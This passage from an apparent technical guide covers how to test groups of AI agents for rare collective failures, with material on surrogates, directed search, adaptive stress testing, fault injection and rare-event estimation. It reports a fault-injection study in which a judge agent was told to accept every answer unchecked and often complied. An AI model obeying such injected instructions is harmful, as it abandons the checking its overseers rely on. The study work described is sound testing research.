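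S_i × rV_c / (V_n + rV_c),

where V_c is the variance between the true averages of the configurations and V_n is the average variance between replicates.

In the pricing example, V_c is 68, V_n is 100, and the private channel's true index is 0.53. The estimate would approach 0.21 with one run per configuration, 0.41 with five and 0.49 with twenty. Adding configurations doesn't correct this underestimate. In one of Kouye and Mazo's tests, the true indices were 0.2 and 0.8, but estimates with five replicates and strong noise stayed well below them even with very large samples. The formula gives 0.1 and 0.4 for this test.

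Kouye and Mazo recommend increasing the number of replicates per configuration in proportion to the cube root of the budget. With eight times as many runs, this means twice as many replicates and four times as many configurations. The best number of replicates also depends on the noise, which the tester can estimate by running about ten configurations twice each and taking half the average squared difference between the two results. Their formula omits the half, which makes the recommended number of replicates about 60% too high.

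A tester can avoid most of these repeats by using the dummy factor described earlier to estimate the noise, then subtracting that estimate from the total variance. The tester can then use one set of single runs both to look for failures and to estimate indices, although the indices will be less precise.

### A cheap sweep over group size

Group size is one of the most expensive factors to vary because every extra agent adds model calls. Flint and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) varied it from one agent to about 10,000 by replacing the language model with a table of its choices.

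In their word-matching game, described earlier, a match earns both players 100 points and a mismatch costs them 50. Each agent remembers up to five of its most recent interactions, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger group. A remembered interaction has four possible outcomes, because each player could have chosen either word. The number of possible memories is therefore

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

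The researchers recorded the model's word probabilities for each memory in a table, so the simulated agents could draw their words from it without calling the model again. A direct run with 10,000 agents needs at least 60,000 model calls, because it takes at least three rounds of 10,000 interactions, with two choices in each interaction. A thousand such runs would need at least 60 million calls, while the table has only 1,365 entries for each model and pair of words.

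Flint and colleagues checked the table in two ways, described in the supplement to their 2025 preprint. First, they compared its probabilities with 1,000 written answers for each of 64 memories, using Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Four of the 64 differed at the 5% significance level, about as many as chance would produce. Second, they compared simulated and direct runs of whole groups in three combinations of model and words, and the results matched closely. For each group size, they had 1,000 simulated runs but only 50 direct ones, or 20 for Llama.

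These checks are good evidence for the typical outcome but weak evidence for rare ones. An outcome that never appears in 50 direct runs could still have a true rate of up to 6%. Small errors in the table can also have large effects on a group. In the earlier conformity example with 1,000 agents, halving the bias raises the chance of the bad state from 0.5% to 10%, but it changes the probability of an agent's choice in an evenly split group by only 2 percentage points. A comparison with 1,000 written answers could easily miss a difference that small.

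### How interaction changed the agents' preferences

Flint and colleagues built tables for four models and eleven pairs of words, most of them socially sensitive. They found that interaction had three effects in groups of 24. Some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had. Others developed a preference although single agents were neutral, as Llama and GPT-4o agents did with "White" and "African". Others reversed their members' preference, as both models did with "straight" and "gay". A classic model of the game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces only amplification.

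The results also differed between models. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Single agents had nearly the same preferences across all four models. Flint and colleagues call these effects misalignment because the group's choice differs from what its members prefer alone, without claiming that either word is harmful.

As noted earlier, the favoured word won more often as groups grew, until it won every time. The extremes were Llama with "short" and "tall", which needed only two agents, and Qwen with "Black" and "White", which needed about 10,000. The table gives the published figures for GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African":

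| Agents | Share of runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100%, after rounding |

The earlier figure of 63% for the smallest group came from the preprint. The last figure is rounded to three significant digits, so up to one run in 2,000 could have ended on "White".

For very large groups, the researchers used an equation instead of simulated runs. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j, then

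dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The equation shows which agreements would survive a small disturbance. According to the preprint, agreement on either "White" or "African" is stable for GPT-4o. A group of 1,000 that starts with empty memories almost always settles on "African", but one that already agrees on "White" would tend to stay there. A sweep over group size that always starts from empty memories would miss the stable agreement on "White".

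### What a test at one group size misses

The Llama preference mentioned earlier, which reversed only in groups of six or more, was for "straight" over "gay". A tester with five agents would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a group of six. Results from large groups can also be misleading about small ones. A tester who ran GPT-4o in groups of 1,000 would almost never see agreement on "White", although it happens in 28% of groups of ten. In two of the Llama cases, large groups often failed to agree, while smaller ones always agreed.

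Group size can affect the outcome by changing the role of chance or by changing what each agent sees. In Flint and colleagues' game, an agent's prompt is the same at every group size, so each agent follows the same rule and only the role of chance changes. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, every agent sees a list of the others' opinions, which gets longer as the group grows. Because bias tended to weaken with size but conformity didn't, De Marzo and colleagues conclude that larger groups are at least as likely to get stuck on the wrong side as the groups of 50 in their main experiment.

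A table recorded at one group size captures only the effect of chance. If anything in the prompt depends on the number of agents, the tester has to record a new table for each size. The tester should also run a few real groups below, at and above the planned size.

The method works because an agent's whole state is a short list of words. With ten possible words instead of two, there would be about 10 billion possible memories, and no table could hold every possible conversation in plain language. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. The bias still appeared and grew with group size, but the higher cost limited them to a narrower range of sizes, and they haven't yet established whether reversals also occur in this version. Each of their groups consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other.

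### Surrogates for the whole simulation

Flint and colleagues' table is a surrogate for the decisions of single agents, but most surrogates replace the whole simulation. To build one, the tester runs perhaps a few hundred configurations and fits a statistical model that predicts the result from the factors. The tester then uses the model to estimate the results of millions of other configurations.

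A Gaussian process, also known as kriging, predicts the result of a new configuration x from the results of similar ones:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

Here y lists the results so far (usually after subtracting their mean), k(x) lists how similar x is to each tested configuration, and K is a table of the similarities between tested configurations, with the noise variance added along its diagonal. The method also gives an error bar, which widens with distance from the tested configurations. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of results, but Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, explain that averaging the replicates at each configuration first gives identical predictions. With 500 configurations and 20 replicates of each, this reduces the main calculation by a factor of 8,000.

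Decision trees split the configurations by simple rules, such as "more than 30 agents", and predict the average result in each part. They handle abrupt changes and unordered factors better than a standard Gaussian process. A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the runs. A single failing run is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so it has no influence on those trees.

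Neural networks can fit more complicated patterns but usually need more data. Norton and colleagues describe a tumour simulation in which a neural network replaced the equations inside each immune cell, with an accuracy above 98%. That may be enough for studying average tumour growth, but a surrogate with 98% accuracy could still mispredict every instance of an event that occurs less than 2% of the time.

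A smaller language model can also stand in for a large one, but this is risky because the two may behave differently. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models in a family tended to conform more, and Flint and colleagues' models sometimes settled on opposite words. The smaller model is more useful for choosing which configurations to test with the large one. Suppose one configuration in 1,000 always fails with the large model, and the tester has time for 1,000 runs. Testing random configurations gives a 63% chance of finding a failure. The tester could instead spend half the runs on the 5% of configurations that look worst with the small model, and half on random ones. If that 5% contains 60% of the large model's failures, the chance rises above 99%. If it contains none, the chance falls to 39%. Keeping half the runs random limits the loss when the small model predicts the large model's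 failures poorly.

### Adaptive sampling

With adaptive sampling, the tester updates the surrogate during the sweep and uses it to choose the next runs. Binois and colleagues' method chooses whichever run would most reduce the surrogate's expected squared error, averaged over the whole configuration space. That run may be a new configuration or a repeat where results are noisy. This is an efficient way to make the surrogate accurate overall.

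This method is poor at finding rare failures because a region that covers 0.1% of the space gets only about 0.1% of the weight in the average. Once it has estimated the smoothness and noise, it also chooses new runs based only on where the earlier runs were, not on their results, so a near miss doesn't directly lead to more runs nearby. To find failures, it is better to choose the next runs by their predicted severity or by how close they are to the suspected boundary of the failure region.

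### How a smooth surrogate can erase a failure

Many surrogates assume that similar configurations give similar results. Norton and colleagues warn that this may not hold for systems with tipping points, and Rohr and Nardini note that nearby parameter values in agent-based models can produce very different patterns.

Suppose a tester runs 21 configurations, with message delays from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A delay of 0.5 causes a failure, with a severity score of 1, and every other delay scores 0. A simple smooth surrogate predicts the score at delay x as an average of all 21 results, weighted by the Gaussian kernel from the previous section. With a width of θ = 0.1, the weights at x = 0.5 add up to about 5, and the failing run's own weight is 1. The surrogate therefore predicts a score of about 0.2 for the configuration that failed, and it predicts no failure at any delay. A Gaussian process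 can produce a similar error if the failing result is modeled as noise.

The usual measures of fit don't reveal the problem. In the refund example, a surrogate that predicts the loss from order volume alone explains 99% of the variance, yet it predicts no failures.

To catch such mistakes, the tester should look at the largest errors instead of the average one. The tester leaves out one configuration at a time, predicts its result from the others, and repeats the configurations whose real results were much worse than predicted. If they keep failing, the surrogate has probably smoothed over a real failure region, and the tester should run more configurations nearby to find its edges. If the repeats pass, the configuration may fail only occasionally, and the tester still needs to count the original failure. A few repeats can't rule out a rare failure, since a configuration that fails 5% of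 the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 repeats in a row.

This check works only if the sweep includes at least one failing run. Otherwise the surrogate can fit every result well and still miss the failure, like the classifier in the previous section. A Gaussian process's error bars would not reveal the problem, because they rely on the same assumption of smoothness. The tester should therefore use part of the budget for real runs in areas that the surrogate predicts are safe. Even 299 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate there is probably below 1%.

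## Searching for failures and injecting faults

A parameter sweep mostly uses configurations chosen in advance, while a directed search uses each result to choose the next run. The search can therefore reach a tiny failure region, as long as the severity score rises as the runs get closer to it. In fault injection, the tester deliberately causes a small error, such as a lost message, and watches whether the group recovers. In a few hundred runs, either method can produce a failure that ordinary testing might not show in a million. But the failure rate in these runs doesn't indicate how often the system would fail in normal use.

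### Trying to break a conclusion

Miller (1998), in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, proposed testing a simulation by having a search algorithm try to overturn its conclusion. Suppose a developer has concluded that the pricing agents keep their average markup below 10%. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Give each factor a narrow range around its usual value.
2. Run a number of configurations within those ranges.
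3. Keep the configurations with the highest markups, change them slightly and run the new versions.
4. Repeat until the markup stops rising or the budget runs out.

If the markup passes 10%, the conclusion depends on settings that the developer may not know precisely. Miller applied the method to World3, a model of global population, industry and resources, and found small nonlinear effects that strongly influenced its results.

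Small changes can have a large effect when they occur together. If an outcome is the product of ten factors, raising one by 10% raises the outcome by 10%, but raising all ten by 10% raises it by 159%.

In the conformity example, a directed search can also find the failure that requires two changes. If the severity score is the group's recovery time, the search keeps the lower bias because that change slows recovery most. It then raises conformity and reaches the lasting bad state.

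How well a search finds failures depends on the score that guides it. In the refund example, a search for the largest daily loss would concentrate on busy days and find the jump in losses only by luck. Scoring each run by how long agents rely on a cancelled approval would guide the search towards that jump.

### A worked search on a shared queue

Evolutionary algorithms are common in such searches because they can handle results that change abruptly and factors whose values have no natural order. Stonedahl and Wilensky (2011), in *Finding Forms of Flocking*, used one to find parameter values that make simulated birds flock in particular ways, such as in a V. The algorithm keeps a population of configurations, selects the best-scoring ones as parents, mixes the parents' values to make new configurations (crossover) and changes some values at random (mutation).

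The following example applies this to agents that send jobs to a shared queue. All its numbers are invented for illustration. The failure is a gap of at least ten minutes in which the queue completes no jobs, at any point in a one-hour run. The severity score is the longest gap in minutes divided by ten. The tester varies four factors:

- the number of agents, from 2 to 50
- how long an agent waits before it resends a rejected job, from 1 to 60 seconds
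- the number of places in the queue, from 5 to 100
- whether agents can see how long the queue is

In each round, the tester runs 20 configurations once, then runs the four highest-scoring ones four more times each. The two with the highest averages in these repeats become the parents of the next 20. Each new configuration takes each of its values from one parent or the other, and mutation then changes one of its numbers by up to 20%. The table shows the two parents from each round. None of these parents let agents see the length of the queue.

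| Round | Agents | Wait before resending | Places | First score | Average of four repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 20 s | 60 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 s | 25 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 31 | 3 s | 25 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 34 | 3 s | 60 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 38 | 3 s | 25 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 34 | 3 s | 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The first round selected a large group that resent slowly and a small group that resent quickly. Crossover combined the large group with the small group's short wait before resending, and the scores roughly doubled. In the third round, a configuration with 38 agents had a gap of 12 minutes, and one of its four repeats also failed.

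The first score is higher than the average of the repeats in every row, because selecting the highest noisy scores tends to pick runs with unusual luck. The tester should therefore judge a configuration by its repeats alone. One failure in four repeats is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.6% to 81%.

The tester should write down the stopping rule before the search begins. This search was set to stop when a failing configuration failed again in a repeat, when the best average hadn't risen by 0.05 for three rounds, or after 1,000 runs. The first condition stopped it after 108 runs. If the second had stopped it, the tester would know only that this search had got stuck, and should start another from new random configurations.

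### Rewarding new kinds of outcome

A search for the highest score tends to settle on one kind of failure, and it can't look for a failure that nobody has defined. In *Beyond Corroboration*, Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015) similarly criticise Miller's method for staying near the usual parameter values, needing a target to measure distance from, and narrowing as it proceeds. Their alternative, pattern space exploration, rewards a configuration for producing an unusual outcome, whether good or bad.

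The tester first chooses two or three measures of a run, such as the share of jobs completed and how unequally the agents share the queue, and divides their ranges into cells, each representing one pattern. The algorithm starts with random configurations and keeps a count of how many have landed in each cell. To pick a parent, it draws two configurations at random and takes the one whose cell has the lower count. Crossover and mutation then produce new configurations as before. When several configurations share a cell, the algorithm keeps one at random, so a common pattern has no more candidate parents than a rare one.

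Chérel and colleagues tested this on 128 simulated birds with five free parameters. The algorithm found all five kinds of behaviour that physicists had already described for such flocks, including birds that scatter like a gas and birds that move together in a fixed formation. With up to 100,000 configurations per method, it also found many more patterns than a grid, Latin hypercubes or a Sobol' sequence, and it missed only a few of the patterns they found.

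The researchers then explored a model of 1,145 Soviet cities that reproduced the cities' historical growth well. Some of the 4,555 patterns they found were absurd. In one, most cities lost at least nine-tenths of their population within eleven years. In another, growth was implausibly high because one parameter, the bonus that cities receive for trading with one another, was more than twice its realistic value. The first pattern casts doubt on the model's rules, while the second shows that the researchers had allowed too wide a range for that parameter. A tester of AI agents would have to sort strange outcomes in the same way.

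The method has two drawbacks for language-model agents. First, Chérel and colleagues ran each flock configuration 100 times and recorded the median. If 40 of those runs ended in a failure, the median would still lie among the ordinary outcomes, so the algorithm would miss the failure. Testers can avoid this by recording the cell of every run. Second, the flock experiment took 10 million runs, which would cost about $25 million at 2,500 model calls per run and a tenth of a cent per call. With a few thousand runs, a tester can fill only a coarse map of perhaps 100 cells.

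The search also finds new patterns more slowly over time, but this doesn't prove that few remain. In the city model, it stopped finding new ones after about 13.5 million evaluations. Chérel and colleagues point out that this can mean either that the model has no more patterns or that the rest are very hard to reach.

### Finding the most probable path to failure

The methods so far search over configurations. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searches over the chance events within a run. The researchers argue that a tester can nearly always reach some failure if the environment is hostile enough, since an oncoming car can swerve at the last moment. They therefore look for the failure path with the highest probability. If x_t is the chance event at step t, s_t is the state of the simulation and p gives the probability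 of each event, the goal is to maximise

p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × ... × p(x_T | s_T)

over all paths that end in failure. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to earn a reward, chooses the events. Its reward has three parts:

- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities
- a bonus if the run ends in failure
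- a penalty if it doesn't, equal to how far the run was from failing.

Suppose each of 20 messages between agents has a 5% chance of a long delay. Each extra delay lowers the reward by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, which steers the algorithm toward failures that need few delays. A path in which only three particular messages are late has a probability of about 1 in 19,000, compared with about 1 in 17 trillion for ten particular messages.

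A failure can be more probable than the most likely path to it, because other paths can lead to the same failure. If any three delays would cause it, there are 1,140 such paths, with a combined probability of 6%.

Many simulators don't let a tester see their internal state or set each event directly. Lee and colleagues instead let the search algorithm choose random seeds. It returns to an earlier point in a simulation by replaying the same seeds from the start. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the same approach for a simulator with separate models of sensors, aircraft and pilots.

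The algorithm stores the seeds it has tried as a tree. At each point in the tree, it picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n),

where Q is the average total reward of the paths that used this seed, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times it has tried the seed, and c sets how much it explores. It adds a new seed whenever the point has fewer than kN^α. With the researchers' settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, this allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. When the path leaves the tree, random seeds complete the run, and the result updates Q along the path. The algorithm keeps the best path it has seen and stops after a fixed number of runs.

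### The aircraft results

Lee and colleagues searched for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. With 2,000 simulations per encounter, the search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. With 1,000 simulations per encounter, it found failures in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random sampling found none in the same computing time.

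These shares are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then chose the pilots' movements. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the researchers couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

One of the three-aircraft failures closely resembles a collective failure among AI agents. Each pair of aircraft agrees which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In the failure, all three received conflicting messages, followed the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The rule worked for any two aircraft, so testing pairs could not have revealed the problem. The developers already knew about it and were working on a solution.

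The researchers also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, by running both on the same seeds and rewarding paths on which only one of them failed. The search for paths on which only ACAS X failed found 28 among the 27,000 it returned. A separate search for paths on which only TCAS failed found 39 among another 27,000. A developer could use the same design before upgrading the model behind a group of agents, to look for failures that the upgrade would introduce.

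The method needs some changes for language-model agents. With a hosted model, replaying the seeds may not reproduce the run. Word probabilities also make a poor reward, because longer replies are less probable simply for having more words. It is better for the search to control only the environment, such as message delays, tool outages and job arrivals, and to save the full state of a run at each point in the tree.

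### Injecting faults

When a collective failure starts with a local fault, the tester can cause the fault instead of waiting for it. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a corrupted message, and the group fails in 40% of those runs. In ordinary testing, this failure would occur on average once in 2,500 runs. If the tester corrupts a message in every run, it would occur in 40% of them. The tester then has to estimate from other data how often messages become corrupted.

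*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2025) tested six systems on four kinds of task, either rewriting an agent's role so that it made mistakes or inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in simple chains, 10.5% in flat groups of peers and 5.5% in hierarchies, where one agent oversees others that also talk to each other. Letting agents challenge one another's work and adding an agent to inspect messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

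Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, extended this approach in February 2026 from faulty agents to 15 types of fault:

| Where the fault occurs | Fault types | Method of injection |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Ambiguous role; blind trust in another agent | Change an agent's standing instructions |
| Instruction | Contradictory task; vague task | Change the user's request |
| Planning | Plan that can't be carried out; missing key information | Rewrite an agent's output |
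| Memory | Lost history; overloaded context | Cut or compress the conversation |
| Reasoning | Invented facts | Rewrite an agent's output |
| Action | Wrong tool; wrong values; wrong format | Rewrite a request to a tool |
| Communication | Message sent back to its sender; repeated message; message sent to the wrong agents | Redirect or copy messages |

They tested three existing systems, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT passes programming tasks along a chain of specialised agents. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, with a judge that sends faulty answers back for correction. In Camel, two agents playing a user and an assistant shop on a simulated website. The robustness score is

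tasks solved with the fault / tasks solved without it,

counting only tasks that the system solved in its fault-free run. The ranges in the table cover both models.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Ambiguous role | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6–71% |
| Contradictory or vague task | 14% or less | 17–41% |
| Communication faults | Over 93% | Not tested |

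MetaGPT coped well with communication faults because ordinary code filters out duplicate and misdirected messages before any agent reads them. This is good evidence for handling such faults in code instead of relying on the agents to notice them.

GPT-5, the stronger model, handled some faults better than DeepSeek-V3. When MetaGPT received invented facts, it scored 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. But a blind-trust fault reversed the order in Table-Critic. The injection told the judge to accept every answer without checking, then inserted errors into the answers. The GPT-5 judge followed the instruction and the score fell to 6%, while the DeepSeek-V3 judge often ignored it and the score was 71%. An inspector like the one in Huang and colleagues' study therefore can't protect a group if a fault stops it from checking.

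Blind trust is a combination of two faults, because a judge that checks nothing does no harm until an agent makes a mistake. Most combinations remain untested. The 15 fault types form 105 pairs. If the tester also varies where and when each fault occurs, a system with five agents and 20 steps has 1,500 possible single faults and about 1.1 million pairs. A directed search can treat the type, place and time of each fault as factors.

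### How far the fault results can be trusted

Jia and colleagues conclude that a system's structure matters about as much as its model, and that loops with checking are safer than chains. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that chains are fragile. However, MetaGPT and Table-Critic do different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of structure. A table question may be easier to repair than a program. The structural labels are also unreliable, since Jia and colleagues describe MetaGPT as both hierarchical and sequential. Adding and removing the judge within one system would better show whether checking helps.

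No agent, alone or in a group, can fully meet a contradictory request, so the low scores on contradictory tasks aren't evidence of a collective problem. One such task asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100 but caps the discount at $5. It would be more useful to measure whether the group noticed the contradiction and asked the user about it.

Each task was also run only once per condition. With GPT-5 and no fault, Camel solved 38% of its tasks. If every task had the same 38% chance of success, a second fault-free run would solve only 38% of the tasks that the first had solved, giving a robustness score of 38% without any fault. If each task either always or never succeeded, the score would be 100%. Repeating the fault-free run would show how much of a low score comes from chance.

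So few runs cannot show how often rare outcomes occur. Even if a system had survived a fault in all 164 programming tasks, the fault could still cause failure in up to 1.8% of such runs.

### Deciding whether a found failure matters

The main objection to directed search is that an optimiser will find failures that are too improbable to matter or that exist only in the simulator. Lee and colleagues' results support this objection. They judged that all 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed would be very rare in real flying. Some other near collisions happened only when a pilot swerved suddenly towards another aircraft. This is less likely in real flying because pilots get an earlier warning about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out.

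Rarity alone is a weak reason to ignore a failure. A failure that occurs once in a million runs will happen about ten times a year in a system that runs ten million times a year. But fixing a failure also has drawbacks. ACAS X could guard against sudden swerves by intervening earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts. Before deciding whether to fix a failure, a tester should replay it, perturb it, simplify it and estimate its probability.

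The tester first replays the failing case with the same seeds, or with the recorded replies if the model is hosted, to confirm that the failure event occurred. Fresh runs then show whether the failure depends on one unlikely sequence of replies. If possible, the tester should also try the case in a second simulator or an isolated copy of the real system.

Replay can also locate the cause. The tester restarts the run from several saved points, 20 times each, and looks for the step at which failure becomes much more likely. If the risk rises in a single jump, the tester can find that step in a 64-step run by halving the interval six times, which takes 120 restarts. Reading the transcript with an automated tool takes less computation but is much less reliable. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent methods whose best accuracy in identifying the responsible step ranged from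 21% to 43%.

AgentSoV is for systems that the tester can't rerun. It divides a run into stages, such as retrieval, reasoning and final answer, and learns from normal runs how deviations pass from one stage to the next. It then looks for the stage where an error would best explain all the later deviations. For example, a reasoning error can't explain an abnormal result from the earlier retrieval stage.

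Next, the tester perturbs the failing configuration by changing it slightly. In the queue example, the tester could try 20 configurations with 30 to 45 agents and waits of 2 to 5 seconds. If most of them fail, the failure doesn't depend on exact values. If none do, the failure region may be very small, although a small region still matters if customers often use those settings.

The tester should also change details of the simulator. Suppose the queue fails only because the simulator always handles agent 1's requests first, while the real queue handles requests in order of arrival. The tester should then correct the simulator and repeat the search.

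The tester then simplifies the failing case by removing one element at a time, such as an agent, a message or an injected fault, and leaving it out if the group still fails. The reduced case is easier to explain and fix. Each removal must be tested several times because a group may pass by luck. If the full case fails half the time and removing an element doesn't change that, five repeats will still all pass 3% of the time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the element was necessary. Several elements will often remain, as Lee and colleagues seldom found a near collision with a single cause.

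**Estimate.** The last step is to estimate how often the simplified failure would occur under realistic conditions, using the rare-event methods in the next section. The failure rate in the search's own runs can't be used as the estimate, because it depends on which conditions the search tested. In the queue example, the search kept moving towards large groups that resend quickly.

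## Estimating how probable a rare failure is

A search can show that a group of agents can fail, but the developer also needs to know how often it will fail in normal use. Testers can estimate this by running the system many times under realistic conditions and counting the failures. A rare failure would take too many runs to measure this way, so testers make failures more common in a controlled way and then correct the estimate for the change.

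### Plain sampling

If k of n independent runs fail, the estimated failure probability is k/n. If none fail, the tester can still set an upper limit. When the true probability is p, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3/n, so excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure among those runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

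Published evaluations are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no instance of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. The true rate could still have been 1 in 930.

The limit also assumes that the detector catches every failure and that the runs are independent. If the detector catches only a share r of failures, the limit becomes 3/(rn), so catching a fifth of them makes the limit five times higher. If 30,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 300 times each, and a dangerous scenario causes a failure every time, the tester has made only 100 independent checks, and the limit is 3%.

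Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than ruling one out. If k of n runs fail, the estimate k/n has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np), where p is the true failure rate. A 10% error therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is a million runs, which would cost $2.5 million at the earlier price of $2.50 per run.

Plain sampling works well for common outcomes. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) measures how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established convention, using 200 runs per configuration. The threshold is the number of agents at which the convention flips in half the runs, and the standard error of the flip rate at that point is only 3.5 percentage points. But if the convention flipped in none of the 200 runs, the true flip rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

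### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulation so that failures become common, then gives each run a weight that undoes the change. If a run has probability p in the real system and q in the altered one, its weight is w = p/q. The estimate is

P ≈ (1/n) Σ w_i I_i,

where I_i is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the group in the earlier example, with 20 messages that each have an independent 5% chance of a long delay, fails whenever three particular messages are all late. The failure probability is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the tester raises the chance of delay to 50% for each of those three messages, an eighth of the runs fail, each with a weight of (0.05/0.5)³, or 0.001. Multiplying the fraction of runs that fail by this weight gives 1 in 8,000 again. The table shows how many runs the tester needs for a 10% relative error under this and other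 changes.

| Change to the simulation | Share of runs that fail | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 800,000 |
| The three critical messages are late 50% of the time | 1 in 8 | 700 |
| All 20 messages are late 15% of the time | 1 in 296 | 107,000 |
| All 20 messages are late 50% of the time | 1 in 8 | 19 million |

The last change makes failures as common as the second does, but it is worse than changing nothing. Each weight is now a product of 20 factors, and the 17 irrelevant messages make it vary widely from run to run. A tester who doesn't know which events matter should therefore change their probabilities only slightly.

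A more dangerous error occurs when the altered simulation makes only some kinds of failure more common. Suppose the group also fails if three other messages are all late, which doubles the true probability to 1 in 4,000. A tester who knows only about the original three and runs the 700 simulations has a 92% chance of never seeing the second kind of failure. The estimate will then be about half the true value, with an error bar of about 10%, and nothing in the results will reveal the mistake. In the remaining cases, a single run can have a weight of 6.9 and push the estimate to about 40 times the true value. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole test, the estimate is correct, but a single estimate is almost never close to the true value. If the altered simulation made the second kind of failure impossible, the average would also be too low.

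*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) warns that importance sampling can do much worse than plain sampling when there is more than one likely route to the rare event. An algorithm can learn which distribution to sample from, but according to *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), this learning may never converge, and the error can be unbounded.

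The best protection is to use a directed search to look for different routes, then build an altered simulation for each. In the example, the tester could use one simulation for half of the 700 runs and another for the rest, and calculate each weight from the average of the two altered probabilities. The relative error would again be about 10%. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the unaltered simulation is also sensible because it caps every weight at 10, but it doesn't make an unknown route easier to find.

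### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It spends more runs on the cases that come closest to failure. The method dates from the 1950s, and it relies on writing a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × ... × P(failure | last level),

where each level is a value of the severity score. The tester takes these steps:

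1. Use pilot runs to choose levels so that about a tenth of the runs that reach one level go on to reach the next. The final level is the failure itself.
2. Start 1,000 runs under normal conditions. Stop each one when it first reaches level 1 or when the time window ends, and save the full state of those that reached it.
3. Record the share that reached the level.
4. Copy the saved states until there are 1,000 runs again, and continue each copy with fresh randomness towards the next level.
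5. Repeat until the runs reach the failure, then multiply the recorded shares.

If 100 of the 1,000 runs in each of six stages succeed, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, where all runs in a stage are independent, each stage adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, to the relative variance. The total is 0.054, and its square root is the relative error, about 23%. A tester who made 6,000 ordinary runs instead would have a 99.4% chance of seeing no failures, and would need about 18.5 million ordinary runs to reach the same precision.

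Real runs are not independent, because copies share a past. If all copies of a run had the same outcome, the 1,000 runs would be equivalent to only 100 distinct runs after the first stage, 10 after the second and one after the third, and splitting would be no better than plain sampling. This happens when an early event, such as which agent becomes the leader, decides the outcome. The 23% figure can therefore be far too optimistic. The tester should repeat the whole procedure from new starting runs and report how much the estimates vary.

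In *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) did this for two simulated self-driving cars moving into the same lane at once. They drew six nested ellipses around each car and counted a level as reached when the two cars' matching ellipses touched. They used only 100 runs per stage but repeated the procedure 100 times and averaged the results. Plain sampling found collisions in only two settings, where its estimates were within about 10% of the averaged estimates.

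### What splitting requires of a group of agents

To make a run restorable, the tester must save every agent's conversation and memory, along with files, permissions, messages in transit and running programs. A payment made through a live service can't be undone and repeated ten times, so the tester has to replace such services with simulated ones. The tester can check the save-and-restore software by using it on some runs without copying them, which should not change how often those runs reach the next level.

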